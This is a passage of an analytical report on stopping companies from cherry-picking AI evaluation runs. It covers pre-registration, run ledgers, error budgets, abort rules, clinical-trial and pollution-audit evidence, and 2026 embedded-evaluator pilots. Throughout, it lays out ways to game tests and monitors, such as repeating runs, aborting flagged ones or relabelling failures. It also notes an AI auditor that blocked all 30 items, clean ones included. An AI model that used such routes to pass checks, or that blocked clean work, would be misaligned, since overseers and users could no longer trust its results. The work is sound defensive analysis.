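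Advance registration and complete run records are each of little use alone. The customer needs the records to tell whether the company followed its registered plan. If there is no plan, the company can show all 50 runs and explain afterwards why the first 49 didn't count.

### What a plan must fix before the first run

The plan has to settle every choice that could affect the verdict, because otherwise the company can make that choice after seeing some results:

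| The plan fixes | What the company could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the code or model under test | Test many versions and present the one that passed |
| The checker's model, by exact version | Try several checkers and keep the most lenient |
| The test set | Drop the cases that went badly, or draw new ones |
| The prompts | Reword the instructions until the checker misses the component |
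| The tools and time limits | Remove the tool that found the component |
| The sampling settings and the source of the seed | Keep the temperature or seed that gave a pass |
| The number of runs | Run the checker 50 times and report three verdicts |
| The combining rule | Switch to a majority vote after two passes and a flag |
| The grounds for excluding a run | Blame a flag on a technical fault |
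| The stopping rule | Stop as soon as the passes are ahead |

Vague grounds for excluding runs can undo a strict rule. If code fails when any of three runs flags it, offending code passes 0.0008% of the time. If the company may dismiss one flagged run as a technical fault after seeing the verdict, offending code needs to pass only two of the three runs. Its chance of passing rises to 0.12%, which is about 150 times as high and the same as under a majority vote.

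Evaluators usually have to experiment with prompts and settings before they can write such a plan. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators who never look at the final set can pick whichever prompt works best on the tuning set without inflating the final score. In the running example, the customer could tune the checker on other programs and finalize its instructions before running it on the company's code.

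### An error budget for repeated attempts

A company that fails one registered evaluation could simply register another. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a rule that makes each new attempt harder to exploit. Their Discovery Certification Protocol tests claims that an AI research agent has made a discovery through its own experiments:

1. **Registration.** Before the agent starts, the claimant registers the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, rules for selecting an output and stopping, and statistical analysis.
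2. **Usefulness.** The agent commits to its final output. An evaluator scores it on hidden data, and it must beat the baseline by a registered margin.
3. **Recovery.** Fresh copies of the agent receive the same starting information but no new experimental results. If any of them reaches nearly the same score, the claim fails, because the experiments weren't necessary.
4. **Feedback.** An optional test compares agents that receive true experimental results with agents that receive uninformative messages.

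If all n fresh agents fail the recovery test, the protocol calculates an upper limit on the chance that another would succeed:

1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted risk that this limit is too low. With 96 agents and an α of 1%, the limit is 4.7%, just below the 5% that the protocol's main audits allow.

The claimant wants the fresh agents to fail, so it would be tempted to discard any audit in which one succeeded. Suppose each of the 96 fresh agents in an audit has a 5% chance of success. All of them would fail in about 0.7% of audits, but a claimant who could secretly repeat the audit 100 times would have a 52% chance of getting at least one with no successes. Two of the full audits cost $54 and $61, so 100 would cost about $6,000.

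Under the protocol, every audit uses up part of a fixed error budget as soon as it starts, even if a fresh agent succeeds or the audit is never finished. Aborting an audit and starting another therefore uses up more of the budget. The ledger also keeps every started attempt, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures.

Ning and colleagues divide a budget of 5% among the tests within a single audit, and they leave open how to divide one over successive audits. One way is the scheme suggested earlier for sequential tests, in which the first attempt gets half, the second a quarter, and so on. The table applies this to the recovery test, with an upper limit of 5%, and to the AI checker in the running example:

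| Attempt | Share of the 5% budget | Fresh agents that must all fail | Consecutive passes needed from the AI checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 86 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 99 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 113 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 126 | 2 |

The shares add up to at most 5%, so the chance of at least one wrongful pass can't exceed 5%, however many attempts there are. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of a wrongful pass, the chance of at least one would reach 23% after five independent attempts. The added burden on an honest company is modest. If the first attempt crashes, the company needs either 14 more fresh agents or a second clean run from the checker. The second run raises the company's chance of a false alarm from 1% to 2%. The last column assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover a violation that the checker always misses, which would pass at the first attempt.

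A limit on attempts works only if someone else counts them. Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the hidden test and secure the records before the audit begins. In their published audits, they collected and checked the records themselves, and none of those audits led to a formal certificate.

One of those audits, which used a dataset about dried beans, shows why the plan should state the grounds for excluding a run. One of the 96 fresh agents created an extra file in a reserved folder, which left the audit incomplete under the original rules. Ning and colleagues relaxed the rule after scoring the agents, and the audit then passed. The file contained only public material, so the change may have been reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to turn a failed evaluation into a pass. The researchers label the new result exploratory and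 publish the original decision beside it.

### How to read a trail of failed attempts

The sealed AI auditor described earlier has a public ledger that reveals little about the secrets it examines. The two sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, each step of the computation and the permitted outputs. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a closely related design that requires new signatures from both sides for any change of scope.

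Besides rejected questions and appeals, the ledger records the signatures, each data submission and the verdict at each stage. The data, the questions and the evidence in appeals stay private.

A customer can learn a lot from the verdicts alone. Suppose, as before, that one in ten suppliers uses the banned component. If the ledger contains every run on a supplier's unchanged code, the number of flags before the first pass gives these probabilities:

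| Flags before the first pass | Chance that the code contains the component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 99.95% |

A single flag followed by a pass is therefore worth investigating, and two flags followed by a pass are close to proof. Without the ledger, the customer would see the same certificate in all four cases.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. But an honest company whose code has an unusual feature may trigger the same false alarm every time, and its run records would then look the same as a cheat's. The calculation also assumes that the code stays the same between runs. If the company removes the component after a flag, the later pass is correct.

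A real audit history shows how a customer might recognise that failed work was repaired. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which one company's AI model audits the work of a research agent built on another company's model. The system stores the audit reports in a version history that records every change. In a chemistry project, a variant of the system blocked the agent's work in five of the first seven audits, then passed it with caveats, then passed it outright.

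The number of problems fell from seven to zero, each revision listed the problems it was meant to fix, and the next audit checked them. The records confirm that 12 of the 14 distinct problems were fixed. With only the verdicts, a reader could not rule out that someone had resubmitted until the auditor gave in. Because the audits are numbered consecutively, readers can also see that number 3 is missing. Dong and Chen explain that this step was a purely automatic check.

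In the running example, each resubmission should therefore name the flag it answers and include fingerprints of the code before and after the change. A reviewer both sides trust could then check whether the change addresses that flag. By default, the CrossAudit protocol also sends a dispute to a person after three rounds, which limits how long a company could keep trying variations.

The sealed auditor's ledger is separate for each plan, so a company that signs a new plan with another customer starts with an empty ledger. The working version is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as either party, a restart may erase the saved plans, and nobody with a motive to cheat has tested it yet.

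### What happened when medical researchers had to register trials

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on whether registration works. A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers can be tempted to present whichever looks best as the main one. This is more like choosing among benchmarks than re-running a test, since few researchers could afford to repeat a large trial in secret. The evidence is therefore more relevant to registered plans than to run ledgers.

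Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute:

| Result for the main outcome | Published before 2000, not registered in advance | Published in 2000 or later, registered before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
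| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit for some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of these trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a benefit, almost the same as the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the results. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute was directly involved in far more of the later trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Another weakness is that some researchers may have registered after their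 trials had begun, since 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000 and the study required only that registration came before publication.

Registration also doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 against each trial's original protocol or registry entry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned main outcomes as main outcomes, and they included 365 undeclared new outcomes.

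These figures cover every kind of discrepancy. For main outcomes alone, the literature review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2009 study that found differences in 46 of 147 properly registered trials, and a 2017 study that found switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials. Not every switch is an attempt to mislead, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, eight of which examined how switching affected statistical significance and found that it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

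Goldacre and colleagues sent the five journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles broke.

Registration made the switching detectable, but checking each trial still took one to seven hours, and the checkers had no power to correct the record. Checking AI evaluations should be easier, because a program can compare fingerprints, settings and numbers of runs. Ning and colleagues already have software that recalculates their decisions from the saved records. But a customer or regulator still has to be willing to reject a report that doesn't match its plan.

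### An answer key that was public from the start

Registration can also fail by accident. Dong and Chen registered a trial of AI auditors on 30 artificial pieces of research, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. They published a hash of the answer key in advance so anyone could later confirm that the key hadn't changed. But a mistake in the list of files to keep private made the key itself public. Anyone could also have reconstructed it from the public program that planted the defects.

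There is no evidence that the AI auditors used the key, but the records can't rule it out. The hash could prove only that the key stayed the same, not that it stayed secret. The same is true of a company's commitment to its code and a customer's commitment to secret test questions.

The researchers also changed the scoring rules after seeing the output of the auditor based on Claude. Under the registered rules, it found 38 of the 43 defects. The new rules accepted more kinds of answer as correct, which raised the score to 43. An AI auditor from another company discovered both problems when it examined the project's files. Dong and Chen accepted its findings, treated 38 as the reportable score and withdrew their claim that the trial was blinded. The version history recorded the late change, but someone still had to check it for the change to be discovered.

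In the same trial, an auditor based on GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces of research, including the ten without planted defects. With an auditor like that, an honest company's ledger would contain as many rejections as a cheating company's, so a customer needs to know the auditor's false-alarm rate before drawing conclusions from the ledger.

### Runs that never reach the ledger

The main gap is that a ledger records only the runs submitted to it. A company with its own copy of the checker can practice on it offline, then register one run and pass. Its record would look better than that of an honest company that had one false alarm and appealed successfully.

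Dong and Chen acknowledge that their system can't prevent its operator from repeating audits, publishing them selectively, or rewriting the history before publication. An operator could audit the same work ten times in ten private projects and publish only the best one, whose history would be complete and consistent. Sending each entry to an outside log as it is made would prevent later rewriting, but it wouldn't reveal projects that never sent any entries.

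The proposal for a sealed AI auditor distinguishes positive commitments, which prove that a particular check took place, from negative commitments, which prove that nothing else did. The enclave and its ledger provide only positive commitments. For negative commitments, the proposal relies on a human auditor with broad access to the company's systems, who would return regularly to confirm that the check still covers the real data and to look for activity outside it.

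If the checker's model is available only through an outside provider, the provider's records could also reveal runs missing from the ledger. Ning and colleagues include such records in their design. This wouldn't work for the sealed auditor, because its model is publicly available so that both sides can examine it, and a company could therefore run it on its own computers. Drawing the seed publicly after registration, as described earlier, would at least stop the company from presenting one of these private runs as the official one.

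### What official guidance requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume that developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

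Reproducibility alone doesn't reveal discarded runs, because a developer can report the random seed of a run that passed, and others can then reproduce the pass. Internal validity may be more useful, because a regulator could argue that a result picked from 50 attempts doesn't support the developer's conclusion.

The appendix also requires developers to make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, for example by giving it more computing time or better tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with this requirement and mentions "pass@5" results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. A pass@5 score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

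Keeping the best of several attempts makes this kind of test stricter, because success means the model has shown a dangerous ability. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A developer that wanted its model to look safe would instead hide the successful attempts. Reporting rules therefore need to cover the number of attempts and how the developer combined them, whether it wants a high score or a low one.

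In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want multiple runs to be a basic requirement and reports to show how much the results for each task vary between runs. Reporting this variation would give readers a better idea of how much a developer could gain by selecting a run, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had done so.

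The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, goes further on record-keeping. It calls advance registration best practice and tells evaluators to keep full logs, document the number of trials, and record which settings they tried and discarded and why they chose the final ones. The guidance is for outside evaluators and mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of AI agents or safeguards, although it notes that many of the same practices apply to agents.

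Under the guidance, evaluators should also label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. This would help a relying party separate preparation from final tests. But unless evaluators record the label in the ledger before they know the verdict, they could relabel a failed final test as debugging.

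## Who should be allowed to start, stop and repeat a test?

Records of runs are easier to trust if the company can't begin an official run alone. Anyone who can start runs can collect lucky verdicts, and anyone who can stop them can discard unlucky ones. The power to start runs could belong to the tested party, the relying party, both together, or an independent body that follows a schedule or a random draw. Each arrangement leaves a different attack:

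| Who starts the runs | Remaining attack | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested party | It repeats the test until it passes | Someone else counts the runs |
| The relying party | It repeats the test until a false alarm appears, or extracts secrets through repeated questions | A cap on runs and questions, with every verdict going to both sides |
| Both must sign | Either side blocks the test by refusing | A deadline, and a stated consequence for missing it |
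| An independent schedule or draw | The tested party prepares for a predictable date, or someone influences the body that sets it | Unannounced dates and a draw that anyone can check |

### When the relying party can repeat the test

If the customer in the running example can start the checker whenever it likes, it can repeat the test on clean code until a false alarm appears, which takes 100 runs on average. Strict rules for combining verdicts make this easier. If one flag in a set of three runs is enough to fail the code, a hostile customer needs about 34 sets on average, compared with about 3,400 under a majority vote.

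The company's best defence is a complete record, because even clean code is expected to be flagged once in 100 runs. The company therefore needs its own signed copy of every verdict, including the passes the customer would prefer to leave out.

Repeated questions can also reveal private data. Rowstron's example is someone who asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks the same about each bit after it. To limit this, the system allows about 40 questions per session. The checker can give only four answers (true, false, unsure or error), so each answer reveals at most two bits and a session can leak at most about 80 bits.

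That is too little for a 256-bit key, but four sessions could be enough. The checker keeps nothing between sessions, so it can't enforce a limit across them. In Rowstron's design, the company issues the ticket for each session and can refuse to issue more. If the customer could open sessions freely, a per-session limit would barely protect the company.

### Requiring both sides to sign

If the company and the customer must both sign off on every run, neither can repeat the test alone, but either can prevent it. A company that expects a flag may keep postponing the test, and a customer could exclude a supplier it dislikes by refusing to sign.

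A veto does most damage when someone can use it after learning the verdict, because they can then select results. Before the run, a refusal mainly causes delay, so the plan can set a deadline for signing and a consequence for missing it. A company that doesn't sign in time has not passed, and if the customer stalls, the operator of the run ledger can sign in its place. This is harder to arrange between states, which may not accept anyone's authority to sign for them.

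A minimal joint procedure could work like this:

1. **Commitments.** The company commits to its code, and the customer commits to any secret instructions for the checker. Both sign a plan that fixes the settings, the rule for a pass, the deadline and the rule for crashes.
2. **Run number.** The ledger's operator issues one run number for this plan and won't issue another while that one is open.
3. **Start order.** The customer sends a fresh nonce. Both sides then sign an order that contains the commitments, the run number, the nonce and the public key of the enclave that will do the run.
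4. **Seed.** The operator marks the number as used. Only after that does a public source issue the random value that sets the seed.
5. **Delivery.** The checker confirms the signatures, runs, and sends a signed verdict to both sides and the ledger without waiting for anyone's approval.
6. **Closure.** If no verdict arrives by the deadline, the ledger records an abort and the crash rule applies.

The company can still run a private copy of the checker, but it can't present the result as official without a signed order. Each order specifies one enclave's key, so the company can't give the same order to 50 enclaves and choose among their verdicts, provided that the key never leaves the enclave that created it. If the plan requires three runs, one order can cover all three.

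The procedure doesn't stop the company from rehearsing before it commits. The operator must also be independent of both sides, because an operator that secretly issued extra run numbers would again make it possible to repeat the test until the model passes.

### When a run stops without a verdict

The company may be able to predict a flag before the checker delivers it, then cut the power and report a fault. If aborted runs don't count, the company can ask for a new run number and seed each time until it passes. This would take 50 attempts on average, and the ledger would then show 49 technical faults and one pass. An unexplained abort must therefore count as an attempt.

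But machines do crash, and treating every crash as a violation would punish honest companies. The table compares four rules for a plan with a single run. It assumes that 5% of an honest company's runs crash by accident, that an offender aborts every run that is about to flag its code, and that errors are independent:

| What happens after an abort | Offending code passes | Honest code fails |
|---|---|---|
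| The company starts again as often as it likes | Eventually, in every case | 1.0% |
| The abort counts as a flag | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| The company gets one replacement run, which must pass | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| The company gets two replacement runs, which must both pass | 2.04% | 1.5% |

In the last two rows, the code fails if there is another abort. Compared with unlimited restarts, requiring two clean replacement runs removes almost all of the offender's advantage and adds only half a percentage point to an honest company's risk.

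The rule can be simpler if the checker is exactly repeatable. After a crash, the operator restarts the run with the same seed and inputs and gets the verdict the interrupted run would have given. The company could then delay the verdict by cutting the power, but not change it. Several machines could also do the same run at once, so that a fault in one wouldn't stop the test. A checker that works as an agent with outside tools may not be repeatable enough for this, and would still need a rule for replacement runs.

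If crashes count against the company, the customer could cause one on purpose. A fairer rule counts a crash against whichever side controlled the part that failed. If the signed messages don't show which side that was, the parties can move the test to a neutral host. They can also do a trial run on a harmless program before the real test, which would reveal most configuration faults.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

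The strongest evidence about taking control away from the tested party comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

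Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. So auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

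- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
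- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported and measured pollution in both groups:

| | Old rules | New rules |
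|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but dust levels exceeded it in 59% of the back-checks. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

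Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from bringing in more honest firms.

The plants with the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

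The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could offset higher pay with a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

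### What the Gujarat results mean for AI

The Gujarat auditors were lenient or invented their readings, while a re-run attack exploits luck in a genuine test. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally therefore addresses evaluator shopping more directly than it addresses re-runs. A company could still repeat an assigned evaluator's test in private.

Back-checks would help against both. In the running example, a fresh run has a 98% chance of flagging code that passed by luck. If the customer has someone else recheck a random 20% of passes, each certificate obtained by luck has about a 20% chance of being exposed. A company that needs ten such certificates has an 89% chance of being caught at least once. Back-checks fail if the checker misses the same violation every time, so some should use a different model or a human reviewer.

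Back-checks should also be more precise for software than for factories. A plant's emissions can change in ten days, but a commitment lets the second evaluator confirm that it has exactly the same code as the first.

Other parts of the arrangement are harder to copy in AI evaluation. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, which made random assignment practical. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, and they often specialise. The regulator could also punish plants severely, and in the year before the study it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. AI evaluators usually lack the backing of such a regulator and depend on the developer for access.

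Even under the new rules, plants in both groups knew the audit date in advance, so a plant could still cheat by running its filters properly only on that day. A company could similarly submit clean code for a scheduled check and sell something else, which is a reason to choose some tests at random after the product is in use.

### Choosing cases at random

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies random selection to companies that sell access to AI models. These companies could save money by secretly using a cheaper model or less precise arithmetic, or charge for more tokens than they generated.

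In their system, the provider first commits to its model, then commits to a record of its calculations as it answers each request. An auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary customers. After receiving an answer, the auditor demands a cryptographic proof that the recorded calculations are close enough to those of the promised model. The provider can't treat these requests differently because it doesn't know which ones they are until it has answered them.

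Their example assumes that the provider cheats on 10% of requests, that a check detects a dishonest answer only 1% of the time, and that it never accuses an honest provider. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance of doing so at least once, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles, so 3,000 would be enough even for a service that answers billions a day. Guo and colleagues report that their prototype slows the service by about 1% or less.

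The example depends heavily on there being no false alarms. If each check had even a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of accusing it at least once, the same as for the cheat. The real system reduces this risk by comparing the distribution of small numerical differences over many requests instead of relying on one suspicious answer.

Random selection also works best against frequent cheating. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests instead of 10%, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks. Suppose the company in the running example releases 100 versions of its program in a year and the customer checks 20 at random. If ten versions contain the banned component, the customer has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. If only one does, the chance falls to 20%. If the company needs only one false pass to win an important contract, sampling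 would therefore probably miss it, so the customer should always test the version used for that contract.

The system also requires an honest auditor, because a provider that learns which requests are tests, or influences how the auditor chooses them, can behave well on those and cheat on the rest.

### Who controls AI tests in practice

Three arrangements from 2026 show how much control developers keep. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, would get access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce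 and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company.

The most detailed terms for any of the OpenAI pilots are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluators | Google worked with four named partners | Anthropic selected METR, and wants evaluators to have expertise and independence | OpenAI selected Transluce and must approve each member of its team |
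| Starting runs | The announcement doesn't say | METR staff can use internal tools | Transluce can run some of its own evaluations on the available models |
| Redaction | The announcement doesn't say | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Publication | Google published a technical report, but the announcement doesn't give the partners' rights | METR publishes its results | Transluce publishes its report, but without results on internal-only models |

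All three developers chose their own evaluators, which the plants under Gujarat's new rules could not do. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so it has one less reason to please the company, but OpenAI still controls access and decides whether to invite Transluce back.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six use company equipment. It also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

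A developer can have extensive power to redact a report even without a veto over it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, just as a ledger shows that a run ended without a verdict, but they can't judge the evidence themselves.

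METR disagreed with Anthropic on one point despite redactions. Under the same terms, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

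OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its terms are not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes the same criticism.

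Evaluators differ in what they are allowed to test. OpenAI's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, limit METR's initial assessment to one large training run. Within that limit, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat searches and experiments meant to bring out bad behaviour. METR can therefore start tests itself, but only on material that OpenAI has agreed to provide.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. It will see many transcripts from earlier runs, which might show whether OpenAI repeated a test and kept the better result. But it isn't clear from Transluce's published terms whether the transcripts include every run, and an incomplete set might leave out the runs with worse results. Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and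 what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a published score was the best of five runs, Apollo would need that confirmation or independent evidence before reporting it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

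The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could also let OpenAI select which results become public. If a model does badly and OpenAI decides not to release it, the public may never see the result. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Customers and regulators would have to rely on the committee to act on any results that aren't published.

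Google DeepMind's pilot addresses a different problem: developers who see the test questions beforehand can train the model on them or rehearse with them. In the pilot, a Gemini Flash Lite model took confidential benchmarks. Google DeepMind's four partners were OpenMined, MLCommons, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The test ran in a secure enclave on Google's cloud, which hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

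Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't prevent re-runs if the developer can start the test again and see its score. Hiding them also makes a hostile evaluator harder to detect, because the developer can't tell whether the evaluator is using the questions to extract secrets from the model. The announcement doesn't explain who can stop or repeat a run, or what happens to the result of an interrupted one. Google operates the cloud and could presumably shut down the machine, so a future version would need an outside record of every start.
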